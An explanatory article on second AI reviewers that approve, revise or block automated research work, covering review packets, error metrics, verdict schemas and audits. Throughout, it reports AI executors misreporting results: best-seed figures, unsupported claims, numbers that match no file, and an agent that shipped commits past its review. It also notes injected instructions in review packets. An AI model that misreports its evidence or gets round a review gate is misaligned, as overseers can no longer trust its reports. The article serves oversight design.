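# Using a second AI reviewer to approve, revise or block research work

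## What a second AI reviewer does in a research workflow

A second AI reviewer is a model that examines research work produced by another AI system and decides whether the work may go on. Many automated research systems now include one because AI systems do so much of the work, including drafting proposals, writing code, running experiments and writing papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, describes one system, The AI Scientist, that generated complete papers for about $15 each, and another, FARS, that produced 100 papers in a 228-hour run. The survey also finds that at every stage, AI systems produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct. A reviewer model is an attempt to close part of that gap.

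An *artifact* is any product of research that a reviewer can examine in isolation, such as a proposal, a script, a results table, a proof or a manuscript. The *executor* is the model or agent that produced the artifact, and the *reviewer* is the second model. The reviewer writes *findings*, each of which is one specific criticism with its location, severity and supporting evidence. It also returns one of three decisions: *approve* lets the artifact pass, *revise* returns it with required changes, and *block* stops it until the executor has dealt with the underlying problem or a human has decided the matter. A *gate* is a point in the workflow that work may pass only after a stated decision. If a workflow has a reviewer but no gate, the review is advice that the executor may ignore.

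### Plausible unsupported success

Builders of long-running research agents worry more about runs that appear to succeed than about crashes, which somebody notices. Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, a report on an open-source system for automated machine-learning research, call the problem "plausible unsupported success", in which a long-running agent reports a result that its evidence does not support. The agent may misreport a real result or claim more than the experiment showed. Sometimes the executor frames the task badly at the outset, and that framing carries through every later step unchallenged.

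An experiment can go wrong in several ways that don't stop the program and still produce a tidy table of results. The executor may generate the reference answers with a model and then score its own method against them. It may divide a score by a quantity derived from its own predictions, which can inflate the result. The write-up may contain numbers that match no output file, or describe metrics that the evaluation code defines but never runs. The conclusion may also cover datasets and settings that the experiment never tested.

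ARIS is designed on the assumption that any long task performed by a single agent is unreliable. Yang and colleagues concede that this may underrate current agents, but they adopt it because they think research calls for strictness. They have no controlled evaluation to support it. But the case for a reviewer requires only that executors sometimes misjudge their own evidence and that a second reader sometimes notices.

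### One project from proposal to paper

In an imaginary project, an executor wants to find out whether removing near-duplicate sentences from the training data makes a small translation model more accurate.

The reviewer first checks the research proposal. Suppose the plan compares a model trained on the full data with one trained on the cleaned data for twice as long. No result could separate the effects of cleaning and longer training. Reviewing the plan at this point takes a little reading and may save the whole computing budget. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system for developing recommender systems in which one agent, the Assembler, writes the proposal and another, the Auditor, reviews it in a separate context before the system commits any training resources. In one case, the review found that a draft aimed at a different prediction task from the one it was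 meant to repair. In another, it found that a design meant to combine distinct contributions from several sources repeated one of them instead.

An AI reviewer may return a proposal many times before passing it. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) describes a pipeline for preparing proposals in which an evaluator model passes each output or returns it with a list of issues. Over 18 production runs, the step that rewrites the proposal never passed on the first attempt and took 9.5 attempts on average.

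The second artifact in the imaginary project is the code. The script runs without errors, but some of the test sentences also appear in the training data, so the model has already been trained on the answers. Kong and colleagues mention a related fault, code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. A workflow can require the script to pass review before the expensive run. In ARIS, a reviewer checks the scripts for correctness, and the system then tries them on a single processor before deploying them in full.

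The reviewer next checks the results. The executor trained each model five times from different random starting points, and its table reports a three-point gain that comes from the best of the five runs. A reviewer can find this out from the output files but not from the table alone. Review at this stage may produce a *claim ledger*, a list that ties each claim to the files or results that support, limit or contradict it. The ARIS experiment audit feeds such a ledger. The audit is advisory and does not halt the work, so it is not a gate by the definition above. It attaches a warning that carries over to later stages, and a claim that failed the audit cannot count as fully supported until the executor resolves the problem. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a more demanding check, in which an agent tries to reproduce the results from the code and the description of the algorithm.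 The agent never sees the reported numbers, so it cannot copy them.

The last artifact is the manuscript, which by now states that removing duplicates improves machine translation, although the experiment covered only one pair of languages. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a Meta-Review Agent that decides at this stage whether a manuscript meets the standard for submission. If it does not, the system returns to its ideas and its ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes) and repeats the cycle until the agent approves.

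If the second AI reviews the work only at the end, which would be simpler, the faulty comparison will already have used up the computing budget and the leaked test sentences will have affected every number in the paper. Kong and colleagues make the general point that errors from early stages can grow as later stages build on them.

A human can also hold the gates. *Paper Pilot* (2026) places gates at scope, literature, method, evidence and claims, among other points, and gives the authority over them to the human who owns the manuscript. Work may not pass if, for example, it contains an unsupported number or a plot that nobody can trace to its data. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), by contrast, an AI reviewer only advises the research agent. The agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, writes a draft, and the reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5.5, re-runs the study, checks that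 the plans came before the results and searches for prior work. The reviewer returns a verdict, six scores and numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to respond and submit the final version itself.

### Tests, graders and journal referees

An automated test applies a fixed rule. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) divides research into 23 stages with acceptance criteria for each, one of which is that at least two hypotheses must be marked "falsifiable". A few lines of code can count the marks, but a reviewer model is meant to judge whether the hypotheses deserve them. The AgentX work makes the same distinction with the example of a proposal that cites existing code unrelated to the proposed change. A rule can confirm that the code exists, but judging its relevance takes some understanding of the proposal. The rule does have the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

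Models also grade finished work to measure how good AI systems are. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents carry out small computer-science projects and write papers about them. An automated reviewer then scores each manuscript, three agents inspect it together with the files behind it, and humans also look at it. These graders may read the work just as a reviewer at a gate would, but no project waits for the score. A grading mistake makes an average slightly wrong, whereas a mistake at a gate lets a flawed study through or holds up a sound one.

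Journal peer review can hold up work, but outsiders do it, and it comes at the end. Kong and colleagues treat it as a separate phase after the research and writing, in which the research community scrutinizes the manuscript. A reviewer model works within the project, on drafts and intermediate products, and may review the same one several times. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as a development tool that does not replace human peer review. *The Last Human-Written Paper* also puts human judgment last, after the automated checks, so that people don't spend time on code that doesn't run.

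### Older versions of the same decision

The choice between approving, revising and blocking research is older than AI. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must clear most federally funded research on human subjects. The regulation, 45 CFR 46.109, reproduced in HHS's *IRB review of research* (2020), gives the board authority to "approve, require modifications in (to secure approval), or disapprove" research. A parallel Food and Drug Administration rule, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the same three options in the same words.

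The surrounding rules are stricter about refusing a study than about approving one. A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. For minimal-risk research, the chair or an experienced member may decide without a full meeting and has all the board's powers except disapproval, which requires the full procedure.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a similar process at IBM, where teams inspected designs and code before testing them. Each checkpoint had exit criteria because, Fagan wrote, a checkpoint without them is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". The team looked for errors and left the repairs to the programmer. The team's report listed each error's location, type and severity, which is close to what an AI reviewer's finding contains. If the repairs changed more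 than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Otherwise, the moderator could check the repairs alone or call the team back. Fagan argued for inspecting early because, by his figures, correcting an error near its origin cost 10 to 100 times less than correcting it in the last half of the process.

Later practice made the decision more explicit. NASA's software handbook has inspectors record an appraisal of the product, such as accepted, accepted conditionally, or review again following rework. The agency's standard for formal inspections, NASA (2013), lets a product move to the next phase only after the moderator has verified that every major defect is fixed, though minor ones may remain. It also bars authors from moderating the inspection of their own work, because their misconceptions could carry over. In a research workflow, separating the executor from the reviewer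 serves the same purpose.

Neither precedent exactly matches an AI reviewer. An ethics board can stop a study, but it judges the risk to the subjects and their consent, and has no duty to establish that the conclusions will be true. An inspection team looks for errors, as an AI reviewer does, but none of the NASA appraisals is as final as disapproval.

### Counting artifacts and counting errors

A reviewer can fail by approving flawed work or by refusing sound work, where "refusing" means deciding on revise or block. As a hypothetical example, suppose it examines 100 artifacts, 20 of which are already known to be flawed.

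| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed artifacts | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound artifacts | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of flawed artifacts that the reviewer refuses to approve, the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound artifacts that it refuses, and *precision* is the share of its refusals that are justified. If a reviewer refuses 14 of 20 flawed artifacts and 12 of 80 sound ones, its recall is 70 percent, its false rejection rate is 15 percent, and its precision is 14 of 26, or about 54 percent. Nearly half of its refusals are mistakes, despite the low false rejection rate, because there are four times as many sound artifacts as flawed ones. Precision can also refer to findings, where it means the share of individual criticisms that are correct.

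The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that a review mentions. Its denominator is the number of errors rather than the number of flawed artifacts, which recall uses, and one artifact may contain many errors. If the 20 flawed artifacts contain 50 errors and the reviews mention 20 of those errors, the detection rate is 40 percent, while recall is still 70 percent.

A reviewer's detection rate and recall do not determine each other. If a reviewer finds one of five errors in a single manuscript and refuses it, recall is 100 percent and the detection rate is 20 percent. If it reviews ten manuscripts with one error each, mentions every error as a minor remark and approves all ten, the detection rate is 100 percent and recall is zero. A refusal also counts toward recall when the reviewer sends back a flawed paper for the wrong reason, such as a harmless sentence. Comparing one system's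 detection rate with another's recall therefore cannot show which is the better reviewer.

Both measures depend on knowing what was there to find. Fagan defined a detection rate, which he called "error detection efficiency", as the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product beforehand. The rate was 82 percent for one insurance company's program, where inspection found 38 errors per thousand statements and another 8 per thousand were found afterwards, including during six months of use. This calculation leaves out any errors that nobody noticed, so the true rate may have been lower. Experimenters who test AI reviewers often avoid this problem by inserting *planted errors*, so that they know what the reviewer should find.

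The names of these measures vary between papers, so a reader has to check what each study counted. For example, Yang and colleagues plan a benchmark that would measure "issue recall", which, judging by the name, is a detection rate because it counts issues rather than papers.

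## What the reviewer is given: the review packet

A *review packet* is what a reviewer receives: the artifact, its claims, the evidence for them and the question the reviewer has to decide. The smallest packet is a manuscript with a request to review it. ARIS, a system built by Yang and colleagues, uses this by default for paper drafts but gives reviewers much more when they check experiments. The contents matter because a reviewer can notice a contradiction only between things it can see.

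### An example packet

Suppose the results table in the translation project reports a gain of 2.1 points, again from the best of five runs. Each run used a different random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. The gains in the logs are 2.1, 0.4, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points, with a mean of 0.6. A packet for this table might contain the following.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | `results_table.md`, commit 4e1b7c9 |
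| Claim | C1: Removing near-duplicates raises the translation score by 2.1 points |
| Evidence files | `logs/seed_1.json` to `logs/seed_5.json`, `evaluate.py`, `config.yaml` |
| Declared limits | One language pair, one model size |
| Checks already run | Script finished without errors; all five logs are present; the value 2.1 appears in the logs |
| Question | Does the evidence support C1 as worded, so that it may go into the manuscript? |
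| Form of the answer | Approve, revise or block, with a location, severity and evidence for each finding |

Apart from the claim, everything the executor entered here is accurate.

The version identifier ties the decision to one state of the files, so a stale approval can be detected. The developer of *twoperson*, a small tool that makes one coding agent wait for another's review, had seen an agent obtain a real review, add three more commits (saved versions of the code) and publish everything. The tool now attaches each approval to a single commit and rejects a report that code has shipped unless the report cites an approval of that exact commit. If the logs carry identifiers too, a reviewer can notice that a table came from an older run. Keeping such records for every file could be burdensome. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests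 lightweight identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) for most artifacts, with fuller links to evidence for selected claims.

A separate list of claims shows which lack evidence and which are too vague to test. C1 is vague because 2.1 points could come from one run or be an average. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a library that turns research claims into executable tests. Before it can test a claim, somebody has to state which cases the claim covers, which quantities it compares and what relation must hold between them. The cases must also have the right statistical unit. If C1 is about a mean, the unit is the whole set of five runs, and 2.1 is wrong. Likewise, the loss of 0.3 points in one run would not refute a claim that the mean gain is 0.6.

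Links to evidence files help the reviewer spot numbers that have no source. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for peer review that starts from the code, illustrates this with a table of claims about a networking method. The table lists the claim that the method works in real 5G deployments as "Unsupported" because the reviewer found no deployment scripts or traces. Another claim is listed as "Partial" because the experiment used fewer than five seeds and one baseline failed. The links have to cover unfavorable files too. If the executor listed only `seed_1.json`, the reviewer would see a perfect match between the reported number and the file. Including the configuration file helps because it shows how many runs there should be.

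Declared limits let a reviewer compare the wording of a claim with what the experiment covered. They also prevent mistaken objections. In an example from He and colleagues, a paper claims that, on four named datasets, one measure predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than another does. The other measure does better on a fifth dataset, but the claim explicitly excludes that dataset. A reviewer that didn't know this would wrongly report that the fifth dataset refutes the claim.

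From the list of checks already run, the reviewer can see which tests nobody has tried, and can repeat the listed checks to see whether the results match. Each entry is only the executor's report, though, and may be true but not very useful, as in the example, where the value 2.1 does appear in the logs.

A precise question keeps approval of one point from being mistaken for approval of another. For example, a reviewer can correctly confirm that 2.1 matches a log file, but should still answer no when asked whether the evidence supports C1 as worded. *twoperson* keeps requests for an opinion in a separate channel, where no answer can count as an approval. The last field specifies the form of the answer, so that a program can detect a review that contains no decision or a finding that cites no evidence.

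### What a manuscript-only reviewer cannot see

A reviewer given only the manuscript sees the figure of 2.1 and perhaps a sentence about five seeds. It can't tell whether 2.1 is the mean or the best run. It may fairly object that the table gives no measure of spread, but the same objection would apply to an honest table with a mean of 2.1.

From the logs, the reviewer can calculate that the mean gain across the five runs is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.5 to 1.7. The reported gain is outside this interval. The interval also includes zero, so the five runs don't even establish that cleaning the data helps.

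ARIS has three access settings. The reviewer may read the manuscript only, the manuscript with result files and other supporting artifacts, or the whole repository, including the code. The middle setting is enough to catch the error in C1. The reviewer needs the widest setting if the fault is in the code, for instance if the evaluation script silently drops sentences that the new model translates badly. Giving the reviewer the whole repository may send source code to an outside company's servers. Yang and colleagues advise against it for repositories with sensitive code or secrets, unless the review can run locally, which ARIS did not yet support.

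*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* gives some idea of how much access to the files matters. Its 117 agent-written papers received lower scores from reviewers that could read the files than from one that read only the manuscripts. The average drop was between 0.42 and 0.86 points on a ten-point scale, depending on which agent wrote the papers. The manuscript-only reviewer was also a separate system with its own way of scoring, so access may not explain the whole drop. Human inspection gave more direct evidence. It found results or settings that disagreed with the files in 5 percent of the papers by Codex, 31 percent of those by Claude Code and 77 percent of those by Kimi Code. A reviewer with only the manuscript could not check for these mismatches. The AI reviewers could read the files but not change them, so they couldn't accidentally repair or spoil the evidence.

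### Memory and the executor's summary

ARIS may send the same work through several rounds of review, so it also needs a rule about what the reviewer remembers. A *fresh* reviewer starts each round in a new conversation and sees none of the earlier criticism. Yang and colleagues make this the default because a reviewer that remembers its previous opinion may look to confirm it. A reviewer can instead keep its earlier findings and check whether the executor has dealt with them.

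A reviewer that remembers earlier rounds and a fresh reviewer can each miss something. Suppose the first review of C1 asks for the mean instead of the best run. In the next round, the reviewer with memory will look for that change and find 0.6 in the table. A fresh reviewer doesn't know about the request, but it may be more likely to notice that the abstract still describes the gain as large. ARIS requires fresh reviewers for its audit of the manuscript's numbers and for the loop that improves drafts. It uses reviewers with memory where confirming a repair matters more than independence.

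In ARIS, the executor gives the reviewer file paths and the purpose of the review, and the reviewer opens the files itself. The executor doesn't summarize them, because the reviewer would then be judging the summary. A summary could accurately report "five seeds, with a gain of 2.1 points" but omit that one run showed a loss instead of a gain, which the reviewer would find by opening the logs.

Even when the packet contains file paths, the executor still has some influence over the review, since it chooses which paths to send and may write other parts of the packet. Text in the packet could also contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, by design or by accident. *twoperson* treats the packet as untrusted input. It limits the length of each field, rejects fields it doesn't recognize, and shows the reviewer the contents between markers, with a note that the contents are data, not instructions.

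### The three ARIS audits

ARIS checks experimental claims in three steps. In the first, after the experiments, a reviewer with access to the whole repository audits the evaluation code and its outputs for faults such as model-generated reference answers. The reviewer writes a report for people and a summary that later steps can process. For C1 this audit might find nothing wrong, because the script scored all five runs correctly and the fault arose when the executor chose one of them for the table.

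The second step maps results to claims, gives each claim a verdict (supported, partially supported or invalidated) and produces the claim ledger. The ledger entry for C1 could cite seed 1 as support for the figure, the mean of 0.6 as evidence against it and the single language pair as a limit. The verdict could reasonably be "partially supported", since the mean gain is positive, or "invalidated", since the claimed figure is far above the mean. An inventory of ARIS's components marks this step as not using the reviewer model. The ledger may therefore contain the executor's own reading of its results, which makes the remaining audit more important.

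That third audit happens while the system is writing and finishing the paper. A fresh reviewer compares the quantitative claims in the manuscript with the ledger and with the raw result and configuration files. It looks for wrong numbers, faulty arithmetic, settings that differ from the configuration, conclusions that go beyond the tests, and results taken from the best seed. It then labels each claim, for example as an exact match, an acceptable rounding, a mismatch or missing evidence. A reviewer can't assign these labels just by searching for the number, because in C1, 2.1 exactly matches one log and the reviewer has to notice the other four.

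### Reviewing the record of a run

An agent's account of its work in the transcript may be more persuasive than the files justify. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for brain-imaging studies that gives its reviewer a *run bundle* rather than the transcript alone. The bundle holds a log of events, the planning decisions, the tools used and their settings, the intermediate and final results, and checksums that reveal whether a file has changed. If information is missing, the checks that need it are skipped or produce a warning, and its absence doesn't by itself lead to acceptance.

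Two further records make selective reporting easier to detect. Before an analysis, a *commitment card* fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. The system stores a hash of the card so anyone can later tell whether the plan has changed. After the analysis, a *claim card* records the claim's status, its scope, the checks it passed and failed, and the evidence it still needs. If the executor in the example had committed to reporting the mean of five seeds, comparing the two cards would show that it reported the best seed instead.

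A claim can fail a check and still be accepted in a more limited form. One sample claim card says that brain connectivity predicts a measure of behavior, with a correlation of 0.190. After adjustment for demographics and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105, or 55 percent of its original size, but the rule required at least 70 percent. The card still lists the claim as accepted, with the words "not covariate-robust" in its scope.

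A reviewer with good records can still miss an error. In a schizophrenia study, an agent had to test whether one kind of brain connection differed more between patients and healthy people than another kind did. It counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction from the hypothesis, so nearly all the results appeared to support it. The automated review missed this error. A human found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot, and after the correction only 12 of 24 comparisons favored the hypothesis. The study did not test the full design, because the researchers had no commitment card and assembled the bundle after the analysis. Chen and colleagues have since added a check that the direction of a test matches its hypothesis.

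*The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes organizing the research record so that a reviewer can check it in stages. The record takes the form of an *agent-native research artifact*, a package of files with separate folders for claims and reasoning, code, the project's history (including dead ends), and raw outputs. Each claim has a statement, a status, a description of what would falsify it, and pointers to the relevant experiments.

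Fixed code first checks, within seconds, that the required fields are present and that every reference points to something that exists. A model then spends some minutes judging the argument without running any code. It scores six qualities from 1 to 5, including whether the evidence suits the type of claim. A causal claim needs an experiment that isolates the cause, and a general claim needs varied test conditions. The next step is to try to reproduce the results without seeing the reported numbers, which is simple to arrange because the outputs have their own folder. This can take days, and claims that would exceed the computing budget to test are marked as unverified. Human reviewers then judge significance and novelty.

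The reproduction runs are small and test only the direction of a result. A rerun of the translation experiment might confirm that cleaning the data helps a little without revealing that the figure of 2.1 is wrong. Comparing the table with the existing logs would catch that error with almost no effort.

### What fixed code can check and what needs judgment

A deterministic script can confirm that a packet has all its fields, that the cited files exist and match their hashes, that a number in the text also appears in the results, and that a mean or ratio is correct. A model or a person still has to judge whether an experiment is relevant to a claim or whether a baseline was fair.

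He and colleagues compared fixed code with a language model on identical packets. They planted 553 errors in result tables from two papers, for example by swapping the scores of a method and its baseline. The code found all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 valid packets. The language model, which got credit only if it pointed to a comparison that the error affected, found 342. With a calculator it found 319, and either way it took nine to ten times as long per check. The test favors the code, because every planted error made a precisely stated claim false, so the checker didn't have to interpret the claims. Even so, the result is a good reason to use code instead of a model for table comparisons that a few lines of code can check.

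The same library found errors in two published papers, which their authors confirmed. In one, the text gives a training speedup of 8.4 times, but the training times in the paper's table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of about 8.7.

Most claims never reach that point. An AI agent tried to write precise, testable versions of 243 claims from 33 research packages. Only 54 got a version that was faithful to the original and tied to evidence, and the code could decide 40 of those. He et al. had designed their set of tests around these same claims, so the figures don't show how the agent would do on new papers. Translating a claim into a testable form can also change it. In a run with a smaller set of tests, the agent wrote 24 versions, and five were withdrawn in review for this reason. One kind of mistake was replacing a stated ratio with an inequality, which is much easier to satisfy.

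A system can avoid some of this work by having the model declare what each claim relies on. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tries this on explanations of credit-card recommendations computed by ordinary software. The model writes each claim in prose and lists the evidence, names and numbers it uses in separate fields. Four fixed checks then test whether the cited evidence exists, whether the names are on an allowed list, whether the numbers appear in the software's output, and whether the claim cites the right type of evidence. The last check was the hardest to pass. After one round of repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost no errors with names and numbers, but 841 of its claims still cited the wrong type of evidence.

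The checks cover only the declared fields, not the prose. In a small study, three people judged 25 claims that the checks had accepted or rejected. All three rejected a claim that mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the allowed list. The checks had passed it because the model had left the claim's declared fields empty. The people accepted four other claims that the checks had rejected, mainly because the software required exact text and treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. Gupta therefore warns against presenting a pass as a guarantee that the whole explanation is accurate.

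The number check would also pass C1, because 2.1 appears in the log for seed 1. It would pass the correct mean of 0.6 only because seed 4 happened to gain 0.6 points, and it would fail the standard deviation of 0.9 unless some file contained that number. ARATest can compare a stated mean with the runs behind it, so it would catch the error if the declaration described 2.1 as a mean. An executor that had picked the best run might not describe it that way, so the reviewer still has to read the sentence in the manuscript and judge how a reader would interpret it.

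## Approve, revise and block: how the decisions are defined

After reading the packet, the reviewer has to return a decision that people and programs can act on. The definition of each decision needs to state what triggers it, what happens next and who can reverse it. If nobody settles who can reverse a decision, an executor that disagrees with a refusal may carry on anyway, or a project may sit idle because no one knows who can release it.

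| Decision | Trigger | What happens next | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports a yes to the question in the packet, and no finding requires a change | The artifact passes the gate | The reviewer or a human, on new evidence; the approval lapses if the artifact changes |
| Revise | At least one finding requires a change, and the executor can make it by editing the artifact | The artifact goes back with the required changes | The reviewer, after checking the repair or accepting a rebuttal |
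| Block | A finding undermines the artifact in a way that no edit to it can cure | The artifact stops, and so does any work that depends on it | A human, or the reviewer once the underlying problem is gone |

A revise or a block decision may eventually end in approval, but after a block, editing the artifact would be wasted effort.

### Blocked work, rejected claims

Brain Researcher, the brain-imaging system that Chen and colleagues built, has seven verdicts, including several that people often lump together as "no".

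| Verdict | Meaning | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The artifacts and claims satisfy the rules in force | The claim may enter the system's memory |
| Accept with qualifications | The claim holds only under stated conditions | Record the claim with its conditions |
| Revise | Specified evidence or repairs could make the result acceptable | Return to planning, execution or the wording of the claim |
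| Block | A serious validity failure prevents acceptance | Stop, redesign, or end without acceptance |
| Reject | The evidence fails to support the claim or contradicts it | Keep the claim out of the accepted memory |
| Defer | The claim passes the internal checks but doesn't yet qualify for the next level of validation | Hold it, for example until an outside replication |
| Escalate | A human researcher or domain expert must resolve the issue | Pause, or send it to the expert |

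A block means that the work can't go forward as it stands, while a rejection means that the evidence fails to support the claim. In one study, the system tested five associations between brain connectivity and behavior in people with cocaine-use disorder, using 36 versions of the analysis. None came close to statistical significance, and the system rejected all five. Another study compared social cognition across cultures by pooling 21 published experiments. The system blocked the conclusion because each cultural group had only six to eight entries, below the recommended minimum of 17, and the groups had done different kinds of tasks. The conclusion may still be true, but these experiments could not show whether it was, and the case ended with a plan for a better-matched follow-up. Chen and colleagues' rule for blocking applies no matter how large the estimated effect is.

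A deferred claim has no known fault but still lacks evidence that the project required in advance. Escalation only moves the decision to a person, so it isn't one of the six final states a claim can have in Brain Researcher.

Accepting a claim with qualifications is useful when an identifiable group of analyses supports it and the rest do not. In the schizophrenia study, half of the 24 comparisons favored the hypothesis, and the result depended entirely on how the analysts measured connectivity. Every comparison that used either of two standard correlation measures favored the hypothesis, and none that used either of two other measures did. Reporting only that half the comparisons favored it would have hidden this pattern. The system recorded the claim as qualified, and the accompanying report names the measures. If no identifiable group of analyses had supported the claim, the rule would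 have called for rejection.

The table doesn't show who may reverse a verdict, and some of the terms are easy to misread. The verdict "revise" means a result is not yet acceptable, but the final state "revised" applies only once a redesigned version has passed the same rules. "BLOCK" is also a severity level. One sample rule checks whether the executor rescaled the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which leaks information about the test data into training. The rule has severity BLOCK, but its default action is revise because the executor can redo the scaling correctly and rerun the analysis.

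### SciDER and ARIS

Other systems use far fewer categories. *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes raw data through to experiments, with a critic that returns either PASS or REVISE. The critic assesses accuracy, completeness and neutrality (the absence of bias). For each, it gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and a repair instruction, so that the other agents can fix the affected part without rerunning everything. The formal definition includes no rule for turning the three confidences into a verdict.

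A domain expert can review the critic's verdict through a web interface. When nobody is supervising, a second agent instead checks the critic's statements against the files. Lin and colleagues added this step because a single judgment by a model can be unstable. SciDER has no equivalent of block, so a leak of the test data and a missing description of a column would both lead to REVISE. Each agent gets two retries by default, which prevents endless refusals.

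According to Yang and colleagues, the reviewer in ARIS's main review loop scores the draft out of 10 and lists what needs fixing. The loop ends when the score is above 6 and the executor has resolved all critical items, or after four rounds. ARIS also records separate verdicts on individual claims in a ledger. Neither kind of verdict can replace the other, because a good paper can contain an unsupported claim, and a paper can be too thin to submit even if all its claims are supported.

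| Schema | Outputs | What they apply to | Equivalent of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Researcher | Seven verdicts | A claim and the artifacts behind it | Block |
| SciDER critic | PASS or REVISE, with a confidence and a repair instruction on each of three axes | The ideas, data report, code and results of one iteration | None |
| ARIS review loop | A score, a verdict and a list of fixes | A draft and its results | None; a low score leads to another round |
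| ARIS claim verdicts | Supported, partially supported, invalidated | One experimental claim | None; "invalidated" is closer to reject |

### Which outputs stop work

A verdict that sounds severe may not stop the work. For example, a "fail" from the ARIS integrity audit doesn't halt the run. The system's citation audit checks whether each cited paper exists, whether its details are right and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. It then recommends keeping, fixing, replacing or removing the citation, and a human decides. ARIS can also propose changes to its own instructions, which the reviewer can reject but not approve. The user sees a proposal as a recommendation only if the reviewer gives it at least 7 out of 10, and the user then decides whether to adopt it.

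Some ARIS outputs do stop work. Its repository contains an *assurance contract* for a program that checks whether all mandatory audits of a paper are complete and current. The program reports failure if an audit is missing, has failed or has ended in an error, or if a file has changed since the audit. If the user has chosen the "submission" setting, any of these problems prevents the system from producing its final report.

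The project's *integration contract* requires each workflow to have a preset policy for when the checking program is missing. If the program determines whether a paper is ready for submission, the workflow must stop. If it only does something optional, such as adding papers to the project's wiki, the workflow prints a warning and continues.

### Stated and derived verdicts

A reviewer can state its decision directly, as SciDER's critic does, or a fixed rule can derive the decision from the findings. A simple rule would block an artifact with any unresolved fatal finding, require revision for any unresolved major finding, and otherwise approve it. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) defines severities that would suit such a rule. A fatal flaw invalidates the central claim or makes the results uninterpretable. A major weakness substantially undermines a central claim but may be repairable.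 A moderate weakness leaves a meaningful gap, and a minor one doesn't affect validity.

When the verdict is derived from severity labels, a reviewer can't label a flaw fatal and still approve the paper, and anyone can trace the decision to the finding that caused it. But the reviewer still has to judge how severe each flaw is. Jin compared AI reviews of 24 papers accepted by machine-learning conferences and 24 rejected ones. Two of the review systems, both running on Claude Opus, rated roughly half of their concerns fatal or major, and they raised about as many of these on the accepted papers as on the rejected ones. Under the simple rule above, reviewers like these would refuse almost every paper.

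Rules can reduce reliance on a reviewer's sense of severity by referring to facts in the record. Brain Researcher's rule about rescaling, for example, depends on the order of steps in the analysis, and its severity was fixed beforehand. Such rules catch only faults that someone has anticipated, and only when the checks actually run. Chen and colleagues treat only the implemented checks as enforced and the rest of their rules as guidance.

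A third possibility, worse than either, is to infer the verdict afterwards from the reviewer's prose. Jin had to do this because four of the six configurations in the study (combinations of a review system and a model) gave no explicit decision. Jin then tested how much the method mattered by comparing three methods on all 288 reviews from one run. In the original pipeline, a model inferred the verdict, and ambiguous reviews counted as rejections. In the second method, a rater judged the overall tone and could answer "ambiguous". In the third, a rater classified the serious concerns, and a fixed rule returned a rejection if any was fatal or if at least two concerned fundamentals such as validity or fair baselines. The two raters were Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro, and a human settled 54 cases in which the raters or the methods disagreed.

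For the four configurations without an explicit decision, the table gives the share of accepted papers whose reviews each method classified as recommending acceptance. Where there are two figures, they come from the two raters.

| Review system | Original pipeline | Tone | Fixed rule | After human adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 62% | 100%, 92% | 46%, 50% | 83% |
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 0% | 4%, 42% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
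| Structured stages, Claude Opus | 29% | 29%, 50% | 4%, 12% | 33% |
| Several agents, GPT-4o | 58% | 58%, 67% | 8%, 38% | 33% |

Each row covers the same reviews, yet the first system looks excellent when raters judge by tone and mediocre when they apply the rule. Raters using the same method mostly agreed, on 89 percent of the clear tone verdicts and 94 percent of the clear rule verdicts, so careless reading doesn't explain the gap between methods. Human adjudication didn't settle on either method. In 25 disputed cases with a clear verdict, the human agreed with the rule 84 percent of the time, more often than with either rater's reading of the tone. But for the first system in the table, the adjudicated figure of 83 percent is much closer to the tone readings.

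The two configurations that stated a decision came out at 12 percent or less under every method. That consistency is weak evidence for explicit decisions, because those reviews recommended rejecting nearly every paper and left little room for interpretation. A better argument is that a required decision field removes the need to guess. A project can ask for a stated decision and also derive one from the findings. If the two disagree, the artifact should stay at the gate until somebody finds out why.

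### When a refusal turns into a pass

Software can treat a clear rejection as an approval. An earlier version of the instructions for ARIS's loop, preserved in Open Skill Index's *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep auto-review-loop*, defined a positive result as a score of at least 6, or a verdict that "contains" "accept", "sufficient" or "ready for submission". A program that searches for these strings will find "sufficient" inside "insufficient" and "accept" inside "unacceptable". Since either condition is enough, a draft with a score of 3 and the verdict "insufficient evidence" would pass.

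The same file gave a different condition for stopping the loop: a score of at least 6 and a verdict containing "ready" or "almost". That is safer, but "not ready" also contains "ready". The instructions were for a language model, which would probably have understood "not ready" correctly. The main risk was that someone would turn them into code word for word, and the code would accept "not ready" as meeting the verdict condition.

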